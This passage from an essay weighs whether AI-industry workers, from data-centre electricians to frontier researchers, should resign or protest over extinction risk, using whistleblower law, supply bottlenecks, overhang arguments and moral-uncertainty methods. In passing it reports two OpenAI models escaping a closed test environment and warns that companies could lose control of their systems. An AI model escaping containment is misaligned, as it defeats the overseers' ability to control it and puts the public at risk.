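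The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill part of the gap in American law. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and warned the government. It is unclear whether present law would have protected her. They consider the Act the strongest of the current proposals, but would extend it in several respects.

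Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In the House, a draft called the Great American AI Act also includes whistleblower protections but would override state regulation of AI development for three years, as Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* reports. That override could weaken parts of SB 53, depending on the final wording. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it.

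| | Data-centre technician | Independent contractor | Chip designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, for warning of a catastrophic risk | Only if a frontier developer employs her and managing such risks is part of her job | No | Only if a frontier developer employs her and managing such risks is part of her job |
| California law, for reporting a breach of the law | Yes | Generally not | Yes |
| New York law, for reporting a specific danger from her employer's activity | Yes | Often | Yes |
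| EU directive, for reporting a breach of the AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if it passes | If her employer counts as an AI company | If she works for an AI company | If her employer counts as an AI company |

An electrician on a data-centre site is usually an employee of an electrical contractor, so the first column describes her position better than the second. But her employer is even less likely than a cloud company to count as an AI company.

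A worker with a legal right may still struggle to prove that her employer punished her for using it. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said that her objections played no part in the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that the remaining employees will notice it.

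## Does leaving or protesting change anything?

Resigning or speaking out can end a worker's career, and the case for either is much stronger if it achieves something. A resignation can lower the risk of extinction by slowing AI development only if the work slows when she leaves and slower work makes people safer. Even if her leaving doesn't slow the work, her protest might change what companies and governments do.

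### Who is hard to replace

Electricians are scarce. AGC's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), a survey of construction firms by an American trade association, found that 81% of firms with openings for electricians had trouble filling them, a higher share than for any other craft. Among firms that build data centres, the most common difficulty was finding workers or subcontractors. Across all kinds of construction, 42% of firms blamed delays on a shortage of workers and 29% on late electrical equipment.

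Data centres can usually hire workers from elsewhere, though. In Abilene, Texas, where a huge campus for OpenAI and Oracle is going up, one local contractor can afford to pay electricians about $20 an hour, while data-centre jobs can offer $35 plus overtime. Builders say houses now take up to two months longer to finish, according to TechSpot's *AI data centers are delaying Texas housing projects by hiring away electricians*. Nationally, data-centre construction pays about 32% more than other projects, according to an estimate in Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch*. Five technology companies expected to spend a combined $700 billion in 2026 (Fortune, 2026), so another $15 an hour is a small expense for them.

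If an electrician quits the Abilene data centre campus, her replacement may well come from a housing site. In that case, the data centre still opens on time and a family waits longer for its home. If thousands of electricians refused to work on data centres at once, employers could no longer fill the jobs this way, because training a new electrician takes years and about 20,000 leave the trade in the United States every year.

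There is less evidence about chip designers. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast that 67,000 new technical jobs in the American chip industry could be unfilled by 2030. That figure includes factory technicians as well as designers, and it predates most of the current boom.

For AI researchers, the best evidence of whether leaving matters is what companies will pay them. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. A Meta executive replied that only a few senior people had received such offers. The offers are therefore weak evidence about most researchers. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes Coxon as one of hundreds of similar researchers in Silicon Valley.

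### When a vacancy slows the work

A data centre can't open until the slowest part of the project is finished. Suppose a crew will finish the wiring in March, or in April if a dozen electricians leave, but the transformers won't arrive until June. The data centre would open in June either way. If the transformers arrived in February instead, the departures would delay the opening by a month.

A Stanford course website applies the same rule to the whole industry:

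growth in supply = the lowest of the growth rates of chips, memory, energy and network capacity

On its figures, chip production grows by 45% a year and the power available to AI data centres by only 15%. Other evidence points to power as the main obstacle in the United States. According to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*, about 600 gigawatts of proposed projects still lack a source of electricity, while 183 gigawatts have signed agreements with utilities. Some transformers take more than three years to arrive. Latitude Media (2026) reported that the research firm Sightline Climate expected between 30% and 50% of the large data centres due in 2026 to be late because of problems with power and equipment, and local opposition.

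The consultancy PwC disagrees. In *The real risk to the AI economy*, it calls the queue for grid connections a secondary bottleneck and says that projects with power, permits and money still can't find enough workers. A single 250,000-square-foot data centre can need about 1,500 skilled tradespeople.

Both accounts may be right about different projects. Many of the sites without power are still only planned and employ no electricians yet. By the time construction starts, a project's owner has usually secured the labour and equipment, according to Business Report. An electrician on a site under construction is therefore less likely to be waiting for a grid connection, but her contractor is more likely to have a replacement ready.

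Companies can also pay to build faster. xAI finished its Colossus cluster in 122 days, when one to two years is more typical, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The biggest projects seem to get what they need while smaller ones wait.

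Memory chips are scarce too. AI processors need stacks of fast memory, and making one bit of it uses factory capacity that could have made about three bits of ordinary memory (Sharma (2026), *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring*). The manufacturer SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030 (Root.cz, *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*). The head of another memory company expects the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027 and thinks supply is unlikely to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst (2026), *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*).

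If chips and memory are the limiting factor, finishing a data center late may not slow AI at all, because another company will buy the processors and install them elsewhere. The frontier developer waiting for the data center might also outbid other users for existing capacity, since Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

But some workers matter more when there is a bottleneck, because their job is to get round it. Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year. If the power supply grows by 15% and efficiency by 40%, computing capacity can grow by 61%, since 1.15 × 1.40 = 1.61. So a power shortage doesn't make a chip designer's work on efficiency irrelevant. The cluster engineer keeps scarce processors running when her employer can't buy more. And a researcher who finds a way to train the same model with half the compute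 has in effect doubled the supply.

Contractors' and developers' records would show how much a vacancy slows the work. Contractors know how many people were on each site and why it opened late, and developers know whether a shortage of buildings, chips or people delayed their training runs. Neither group publishes much of this. An electrician can still learn something from her own site. Her departure could cause a delay if switchgear is sitting in crates because nobody is free to install it, but it probably won't if the crew is waiting for switchgear to arrive.

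### Whether slower progress is safer

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace argued that people who fear a machine that would destroy humanity should consider preventing anyone from building it, rather than only trying to build a safe one first. Delay gives researchers more time and gives governments longer to regulate AI.

The main argument that delay could backfire concerns hardware overhang, the compute that accumulates while research slows. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, imagines a five-year worldwide ban on AI progress during which chips keep improving. When the ban ends, developers can train models with far more compute than before, so several years of progress could happen in a short time.

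An older version of the argument is about how many copies of an AI system could run at once. A single discovery could suddenly produce thousands of copies that think much faster than people if the world has already built a large surplus of chips, but not if the most capable AI needs nearly all the world's chips.

Suppose an advance in algorithms, the methods by which a model learns and runs, will make AI dangerous. Suppose also that compute doubles every year and that, without any slowdown, the world will have enough to run 1,000 copies of the new system when the advance arrives. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters whether algorithms or compute slows down.

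| What slows down | Extra time before the advance | Copies the world could run when it comes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 1,000 |
| Algorithms, by three years | Three years | 8,000 |
| Compute, by three years | Perhaps none | 125 |
| Algorithms and compute, both by three years | Three years | 1,000 |

Slowing progress on algorithms gives people more time, but eight times as much compute is available when the advance arrives. Slowing the growth of compute avoids this problem and may also delay the advance, because researchers need compute for their experiments. The overhang argument therefore gives a researcher who works on algorithms a reason to doubt that her departure would help. It doesn't give the electrician, the cluster engineer or the chip designer this reason. If sudden progress is the danger, they have an additional reason to leave, provided that leaving would reduce the supply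 of compute.

If electricians leave but factories keep making processors, the processors may pile up in warehouses and all come into use when the buildings open. Shortages can also end in a glut. Howell (2026) warns in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that memory makers may later have too much capacity, which would make compute suddenly cheaper. Algorithms may also improve while compute stands still, so that each new chip does more when it arrives. But factories and power stations take years to build, which spreads out the effect of new hardware, whereas developers can use a better algorithm on every existing cluster within weeks.

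Critics dispute the argument even for researchers, calling overhang a second-order effect. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* recommends assuming that the direct benefit of delay is larger unless a close look at the details shows otherwise. Suppose a researcher's resignation delays dangerous AI by a day, and the extra compute later lets developers make up six hours. The net delay is still eighteen hours. Leaving would do harm only if developers made up more than a day, or if the more sudden progress did more damage than the extra time did good.

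Heninger looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies and found none. A reader on the AI Impacts blog replied that research is the bottleneck for most technologies, while for AI it might be compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects racing ahead to avoid an overhang, on the grounds that people are too far from knowing how to align AI.

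Overhang also requires the restraint to end suddenly. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that unused compute would do no harm if governments limited training permanently and developers couldn't evade the limit. Resignations don't have an end date, and if an employer replaces ten departing researchers over the following year, any catching up will probably be gradual.

According to the same essay, history probably doesn't offer a good test. A good test case would be a technology whose equivalent of training compute grew until something outside the industry forced a pause. Developers could supply better evidence from their own records, which would show whether a developer that moves to a cluster several times larger can train a much better model within weeks or needs a year of further research.

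### Work that moves to another company or country

If Americans build fewer data centres, China may catch up. Samantha Dart of Goldman Sachs warned in January 2026 that US power shortages might let China pull ahead, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026). A worker who expects Chinese developers to be less careful than American ones could conclude that her resignation would make extinction more likely.

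China is a long way behind in compute. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* cites an Epoch AI estimate that in 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the world's AI supercomputers and China had 15%. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. China is short of advanced chips, and American export rules stop it from simply buying them, so it can't take over the work that an electrician in Texas refuses. Her refusal could shorten the American lead, but it wouldn't add to China's compute.

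A lead makes people safer only if the company or country that holds it uses the time to be careful. If American developers would use a two-year lead to go faster, losing three months of it would do little to reduce safety. Coxon has said that people in the industry are sometimes too paranoid about China and use this to justify pressing ahead, as reported in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

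Displacement within the United States is more likely. A company that can't build in one county can try another, and chips meant for a delayed site can go to a different one. To measure this, researchers would have to track who ends up using the chips ordered for cancelled projects.

### Exit and voice

Even if one vacancy doesn't slow anything, a company may change its behaviour because people leave or complain. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it ("exit") or try to change it from within ("voice"). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives voice more of a chance to work.

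Leaving can weaken protest from within. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though customers could send their goods by lorry. The customers who cared most about service, and were most likely to complain, switched to lorries first. Losing their business put little pressure on the railway because the state covered its losses. An AI company with eager investors could similarly lose its most worried staff and continue its work with less internal opposition.

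But the possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, because managers listen more carefully to people who might leave. And some harms still affect people after they leave. Parents who move their child to a private school still live in a town with bad public schools, so they have a reason to keep complaining. Changing jobs doesn't protect anyone from extinction either, so on Hirschman's account, a worker who fears it has reason to leave in protest and keep up the pressure from outside.

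The physicist Joseph Rotblat left without protesting. He joined the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up on building one, and he resigned. Few of his colleagues did the same. He agreed to keep his reasons to himself, and people at the laboratory heard that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. The first bomb exploded less than seven months after he left, and there is no sign that his departure delayed it.

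Protesting from inside the Manhattan Project was no more effective than leaving it. In the summer of 1945, Leo Szilard collected about 70 signatures from scientists on the project for a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. President Truman probably never saw it.

Rotblat achieved far more later through the Pugwash conferences, which he helped to found in 1957 and where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. Historians give these meetings some credit for the test-ban treaty of 1963, and Rotblat shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the Pugwash organisation. His resignation may have given him moral authority, but it wasn't necessary for this work, since Szilard, who hadn't resigned, also attended the first conference.

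### Staff revolts at Google and OpenAI

In 2018 Google employees discovered that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. Several thousand signed a letter asking the chief executive to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. In June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company wouldn't renew the contract. Google then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

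The protest almost certainly caused Google's withdrawal. Google had shown no sign of wanting to withdraw before the protest, and the manager who announced the decision reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. But the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, including Palantir, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. The employees changed what their own company did for several years but didn't stop the military from using AI on drone footage. The contract was also small by Google's standards, so giving it up cost the company little money.

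OpenAI's staff won a much larger concession in November 2023. The board fired Sam Altman on a Friday, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday evening, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back. He returned within five days, and most of the directors left the board.

The letter wasn't the only cause, since investors and Microsoft were pressing for the same outcome, but losing nine-tenths of the staff would have left little of the company to govern. The threat was credible because nearly everyone signed and Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Many also stood to gain from a planned share sale. So workers at a frontier developer can force a change when almost all of them want the same thing. These workers used that power to restore a chief executive, though, not to slow AI down. A worried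 minority has less power, and if its members refuse to build dangerous AI anywhere, they can't threaten to take the work to a rival.

### The letter of July 2026 and the resignations that followed

In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, employees of frontier developers asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, but they made no threat. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted more than 1,100 signers, and Nolan's count was higher. The letter followed the escape of two OpenAI models from a closed test environment.

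Several of Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter, so it was partly a statement by management and is weak evidence of whether staff can sway managers who disagree with them. In September the heads of rival developers agreed that development should slow down. The letter may have helped bring this about, but the agreement came two months after it and within days of Coxon's resignation, so it is hard to credit the letter alone.

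Coxon's post had the more obvious effect. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Others were unmoved. President Trump said a strong and smart president was the only guardrail the country needed. China dismissed the executives' warnings as "fearmongering", and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

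The next resignation can't be expected to have the same effect as Coxon's. Lichtenberg points out that more senior people had already said much the same thing. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026 drew about one million, compared with more than 100 million for Coxon's. By September most Americans opposed data centres near their homes, so Coxon's audience already distrusted the industry. Luck probably also helped. Lichtenberg cites research on cascades, in which people come to believe a claim because they keep hearing it. An arbitrary event can start a cascade whether the claim is true or false.

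Coxon was also more convincing because Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks supported his account while still working at Anthropic. Support from current employees made it harder to dismiss him as a disgruntled former one. If those colleagues had quietly left a year earlier, his resignation would probably have attracted less attention.

Joe Benton, who managed a safety team at Anthropic and worked under Hubinger, resigned in late August to join METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He left before Coxon's post, so it can't have caused his departure, but it probably prompted him to explain himself. He wrote on X that it felt like a good moment to say why he had gone. In Hindustan Times' *'We may not survive this'*, he warned that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He called for companies to disclose safety incidents, near-misses and their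 progress towards self-improving AI, and for independent checks that they meet minimum safety standards. It is too early to know whether they will. He may achieve more at METR than he did by leaving, because he can go on testing models for years after people stop reading his post on X.

Earlier departures may also have influenced Coxon, who told the Hindustan Times that he took note when members of OpenAI's safety team left, including Daniel Kokotajlo. He stayed in the industry for some time afterwards, so any influence was slow. But his case suggests that we may underestimate a resignation's effect if we look only at the weeks that follow it.

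### Whether companies give in to pressure

Wiblin, who hosts 80,000 Hours' podcast, thinks public pressure on AI companies has achieved a remarkable amount for modest effort. He thinks it works because many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies fear that staff who come to see them as the villain will leave and that hiring will get harder. He also thinks AI now moves so fast that there often won't be time to wait for legislation.

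His example is a federal bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated privately. Under the draft, the government could halt the training of a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded one court in Washington that the risk was imminent, and each order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden most state laws on frontier AI. After heavy criticism online, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws. The criticism very probably caused that retreat. But Wiblin says the announced changes still wouldn't let states halt training, the power he cared about most.

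OpenAI's reversal on its non-disparagement agreements was limited in the same way. Like Google with Maven, OpenAI gave up a practice that was embarrassing to defend and easy to abandon. No developer is publicly known to have abandoned its most advanced model because its staff objected.

Coxon is more pessimistic than Wiblin about this mechanism. According to NDTV, he said in November 2026 that frontier developers want to go as fast as possible and pay only "lip service" to slowing down so that their employees don't leave in large numbers. If he is right, the threat of resignations is strong enough to change what executives say but not yet what they do. Staff could test this by asking for a measurable commitment, such as not starting the next large training run before a fixed date, and saying how many of them would leave if the company refused.

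Objecting from inside a company has its own risks. According to Wiblin, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings and gave each a different reason. Wiblin found the reasons weak. The company later cited a larger breach of trust but did not say exactly what it was. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, the researchers' colleagues may now be more cautious about speaking up.

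People who live near data centres have delayed more construction than any known protest by the industry's workers. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to a Data Center Watch count reported by Lichtenberg. Some of these might have failed anyway for lack of power, and others may reappear elsewhere. Even so, an electrician who wants to stop a data centre may do more by speaking at a planning meeting in her own town than by refusing to wire the building.

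To find out whether staff protests work, researchers would need to compare similar decisions at companies where staff did and didn't object. They would also need the internal messages in which executives explained why they changed their plans, and figures for resignations and refused job offers before and after each dispute. Lawsuits occasionally make such messages public, but usually years later.

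"I'm not sure I made the right decision in leaving", Coxon said at Stanford in November. He hasn't ruled out going back, and he still wonders whether he would have achieved more by staying to do safety research. He had moved from training models to safety research a week before he resigned, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, so he gave up the job he now thinks might have been more useful. More than 100 million people saw his warning, which they would not have if he had stayed, but he couldn't have known it would reach so many when he posted it.

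## How much a worker must give up, and how to decide under moral uncertainty

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares and, for now, his career without knowing whether it would help. Other workers could lose a home, the right to live in a country or a child's medical care. Philosophers disagree about how much workers are morally required to give up.

Peter Singer argued in a 1972 essay that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, we ought to wade into a pond to save a drowning child, even if it ruins our clothes. By this principle, a worker must take whichever job prevents the most harm, unless her own loss would be comparable to that harm.

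In 1982, Samuel Scheffler proposed limiting what morality demands by permitting each person to give her own interests more weight than a stranger's. Suppose that moving to a bank costs the cluster engineer $50,000 a year and that she values a life at $10 million. She then loses the equivalent of 0.005 lives. If she may give her loss a thousand times its normal weight, it equals five lives, still fewer than the 16 expected deaths in the earlier illustrative estimate. To justify staying, she would have to give it more than 3,000 times its normal weight.

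Kagan, in *Does consequentialism demand too much?*, finds Scheffler's argument inadequate. One difficulty is that merely letting people give their own interests extra weight permits too much. If a man may count his own interests a thousand times as much as a stranger's, he may let a stranger die to avoid losing $20,000, but he may also kill a stranger to gain $20,000. Anyone who rejects the second conclusion must limit the permission to cases where the duty is to help others, and not extend it to duties not to harm them.

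Duties not to harm can also require great sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* points out that you must accept death if the only way to save your own life is to intentionally kill an innocent person. Cholbi similarly separates doing wrong from failing to help. In his example, a biochemist named Gina may take a research job she would enjoy instead of lobbying for a drug that would save newborn babies. She owes the world only her fair share, meaning what she would have to do if everyone else did their part. But this freedom covers only jobs that are not wrong in themselves. An engineer can therefore use it to justify not joining a safety team, but not to justify keeping a dangerous training run going.

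But this duty can't rule out every small contribution to a risk, so what a worker would lose by leaving may still excuse work that contributes only remotely to the risk, as in the Catholic account of complicity.

*Care and demandingness* warns against objecting to a demand just because it requires someone to give up a lot. Someone who would rather keep her legs than her money gains by paying for treatment, however expensive it is. A worker who wants her children to live might see resigning in the same way. But on the illustrative figures, a year away from the job lowers each person's risk of death by only two in a billion, which is worth two cents to someone who values her life at $10 million. Nearly all the benefit goes to strangers, so she needs a moral reason to leave as well as a selfish one.

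### Dependants, visas and shares

If an electrician supports two children, resigning may hurt them as well as her, and she has duties to them that she doesn't have to strangers. Having to move to a smaller flat is a much weaker excuse for staying than losing a child's medical treatment. She can reduce her family's losses by finding another job before she resigns. On the illustrative figures, if she is 99% replaceable, working for four more months while she searches adds about half an expected death. A strict consequentialist may find that too much, but most other people would let her search first.

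A cluster engineer in the United States may hold an H-1B visa, which ties her to her sponsoring employer. If her job ends, she generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. She should therefore look for a new sponsor while she is still employed, or ask for a transfer within the company. Having to return to a comfortable life in her own country would be a real loss, but it doesn't give her a special excuse to stay in the job. She has a far better excuse if she would face prison there. It is also harder to ask her to protest openly, since she could lose both her job and her home if she were dismissed.

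A researcher's unvested shares are payment for work she hasn't done yet. If that work wrongs people, she must forgo the money, just as she must forgo a profit she could make only by lying. Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees' shares don't start to vest until they have stayed for six. He could easily have justified waiting, but there is usually another vesting date after the next one, and the same justification would apply then. 80,000 Hours reports that some people stay longer than they think they should because of such "golden handcuffs". On the illustrative figures, a leading researcher who waits two months adds about 137 expected deaths. She would have to donate more than $680,000 to save as many lives at $5,000 each.

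### If the estimate of the risk is wrong

The table shows what changes if a worker puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 1%, 10% or 50%. The first row assumes that a year's delay always removes a tenth of the risk and that 90% of her work would get done without her. The last row uses the earlier scale, where a healthy life scores 10 and death scores 0.

| | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
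| Expected deaths from a year of her work | 1.6 | 16 | 82 |
| Yearly risk compared with traffic | 7 times | 70 times | 350 times |
| Score a healthy person's life must exceed, if AI goes well, to justify the gamble to her | 10.1 | 11.1 | 20 |

For a consequentialist, the total risk of extinction matters less than how much the worker's own work changes it. Someone who puts the risk at 50% but thinks that only a worldwide ban could help has less reason to resign than someone who puts it at 10% and thinks that a year's delay would halve it.

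The exact probability of extinction may matter even less to a deontologist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a model in which killing an innocent person counts as −1,000 and saving lives, however many, never counts for more than +100. Under this model, nobody may do something that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a person may take up to a 10% risk of killing one if that saves enough lives. If eight billion deaths count as eight billion killings, the permissible risk falls to about one in 80 billion. By that standard, a 1% risk of extinction is as clearly forbidden as a 50% risk.

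Suppose the engineer says 10%, but nine equally well-informed colleagues say 0.1%. Some philosophers think she should move towards their view, while others think she may trust her own reading of the arguments. A simple average of the ten estimates is about 1.1%. If she instead multiplies the ten people's odds together and takes the tenth root, she gets about 0.16%. On the table's assumptions, a year of her work then causes 1.8 or 0.26 expected deaths, so some expected harm remains even if she moves most of the way towards her colleagues' view.

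Her colleagues' agreement may also be weaker evidence than it looks. 80,000 Hours notes that people who work at an AI company are selected for their belief in its decisions. The same caution applies to the people who frightened her. If five friends persuaded her but all took their estimate from one book, their agreement is closer to one opinion than five. The estimate may still be right, but she should read the book's best critics and check whether its author's earlier predictions came true. At the 10% estimate, a month spent on this adds about 1.4 expected deaths, which is a reason to start soon and set a deadline.

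The engineer needn't be certain before she acts. In an example by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. If a cure scores 100, relief 90 and death −100, drug A has an expected score of 90 and each of the others has an expected score of 0. The doctor should prescribe drug A, although she knows that it isn't the best drug. Similarly, the engineer may be right to choose a job that avoids the worst mistake, even if she knows that it won't be the best choice whether AI turns out to be harmless or deadly.

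### Following one theory, averaging several or bargaining

Moral uncertainty means not knowing which ethical theory is correct, rather than not knowing the facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Catholic theologians argued about it in the seventeenth century. Jansenists held that people must avoid any act with even a small chance of being wrong. Jesuits would permit an act if the principle in its favour was at least as probable as the one against it. The Jansenist rule does not help the engineer, because all her options are wrong according to some theory that might be true.

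Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, think that what a worker ought to do depends on which moral principles are true, not on her beliefs about them. They may be right that believing a mistaken theory wouldn't excuse her, but she still has to choose without knowing which theory is true.

Suppose a worker thinks consequentialism is 60% likely to be true and deontology 40%. Philosophers as a group are more divided than this. 80,000 Hours cites a survey of 931 philosophers in which 25.9% favoured deontology, 23.6% consequentialism and 18.2% virtue ethics, and the rest gave some other answer.

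She has three options. She thinks she would do the most good by staying and donating to AI safety, but she would keep contributing to the training run. If she left for a bank, she would stop contributing but donate less. If she moved to her company's security team, she would help guard the developer's models from thieves, though the developer would still be her customer. The scores below are invented. Each theory's best option scores 10 and its worst scores 0.

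| Option | Consequentialist score | Deontological score | Expected value if the scales match | Expected value if a deontological point is worth four consequentialist ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and donate | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Move to security | 7 | 7 | 7 | 15.4 |
| Leave for a bank | 0 | 10 | 4 | 16 |

The simplest method, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory she finds most likely. That is consequentialism, so she stays. But this method ignores how wrong her choice would be under the other theory, and its answer depends on how she divides the theories. If she splits consequentialism into a version that counts only people now alive and one that also counts future generations, and finds each 30% likely, deontology becomes her favourite and she must leave, although she hasn't changed her mind about anything.

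MacAskill and Ord (2018) argue in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* that she should, where possible, multiply each theory's score by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. If she thinks wronging everyone alive is serious enough to make one deontological point worth four consequentialist ones, leaving scores 0.4 × 40 = 16 and narrowly beats the security job.

The third method treats the theories as parties in a parliament. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) give each theory delegates in proportion to its probability, so the engineer's parliament has 60 consequentialists and 40 deontologists. The delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the vote. They therefore expect that, without a deal, she has a 60% chance of staying and a 40% chance of leaving, which is worth 6 points to the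 consequentialists and 4 to the deontologists. Both sides would get 7 from the security job, so they agree to vote for it. The option with the most votes wins, so a small minority can't win by luck.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a formula from economics:

value of an option = (gain for theory 1)^(probability of theory 1) × (gain for theory 2)^(probability of theory 2)

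If we measure each theory's gain from its worst option, the security job scores 7^0.6 × 7^0.4 = 7 and the other two options score 0. But the right baseline is unclear. If it is the engineer's present job, consequentialists lose from any change and refuse to bargain, so she stays.

### Comparing theories and letting one dominate

The three methods give three different answers, and the second method's answer depends entirely on the exchange rate of four. She should stay if a deontological point is worth less than about 0.64 consequentialist points, leave if it is worth more than 3.5, and take the security job if it is worth something in between. Nobody has found an agreed way to set the rate. A utilitarian can say that one disaster is ten times as bad as another, but a Kantian usually says only whether an act is permissible.

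One proposal is to rescale each theory's scores so that they vary by the same amount across all possible options. This gives every theory equal influence before the worker weights it by its probability. But there are infinitely many possible options and no obvious way to decide how much each should count.

Extinction makes averaging across moral views even harder. Suppose the engineer is 99% sure that only people now alive count, which would make her year's work as bad as 16 deaths. She gives a 1% chance to a view that also counts the people who would never be born, which would make her work as bad as 2,000 deaths. The first view adds 15.8 deaths to the expected total and the second adds 20, so the view she thinks is almost certainly false has more influence than the one she is 99% sure of. If the future held a thousand times as many people, the second view would add about 20,000.

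Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Baker (2024) explains in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that the averaging method inherits it from ordinary expected-value reasoning. The worker could ignore very small probabilities, but Parfit's warning about ignoring small risks applies to that too. She could limit how much any number of lives can count, but then saving one person would matter less because she had already saved others. Makins suggests in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* that she replace each theory's scores with how much she would want each option if that theory were true. This may help with both problems, since she would then be comparing her own desires.

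A parliament avoids fanaticism because a theory with a 1% probability gets only 1% of the delegates, however high the stakes are according to that theory. But its majority votes can form a cycle. If three equally likely theories rank the options differently, a majority may prefer staying over security work, security work over leaving, and leaving over staying. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of averaging, but they didn't think the matter was clear-cut.

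These methods are more useful for finding options that do reasonably well on several theories than for settling close cases, where I wouldn't trust any of them. The security job is one such option, since it comes out best under bargaining, and also under averaging for a wide range of exchange rates between theories.

### Precautions that several theories support

The most important step is to move to work that doesn't speed AI up. For the electrician, that may only mean working at a different site when her current one is finished. Deontologists and contractualists would approve. A consequentialist would object if the electrician could do more good by staying and donating, or by taking a safety job that also speeds AI up a little.

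A worker who stays should write down specific conditions under which she would leave, because "if things get worse" is too vague. She could promise to resign within 60 days if her employer hides a serious incident, trains a larger model after an outside tester has warned against it, or moves her from security work to model training. 80,000 Hours advises judging a company by costly actions, such as large investments and deals, more than by its statements, so conditions based on such actions are better too. She should also write down what would persuade her that the danger is smaller than she thought. A deontologist would object that if her work is already wrong, she must stop now, even if none of the conditions has been met.

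Savings and outside friends make it easier to keep such a promise. She should hold her savings in something other than her employer's shares and, if she is on a visa, save enough to cover a move abroad. For contact with people outside the company, 80,000 Hours suggests that researchers and engineers spend some of their working time with a safety-focused group if they can. A consequentialist who accepts Singer's principle would object that $30,000 in savings could save six lives now if she donated it. But if she is a leading researcher, the money may let her leave months earlier, which on the illustrative figures prevents far more than six deaths.

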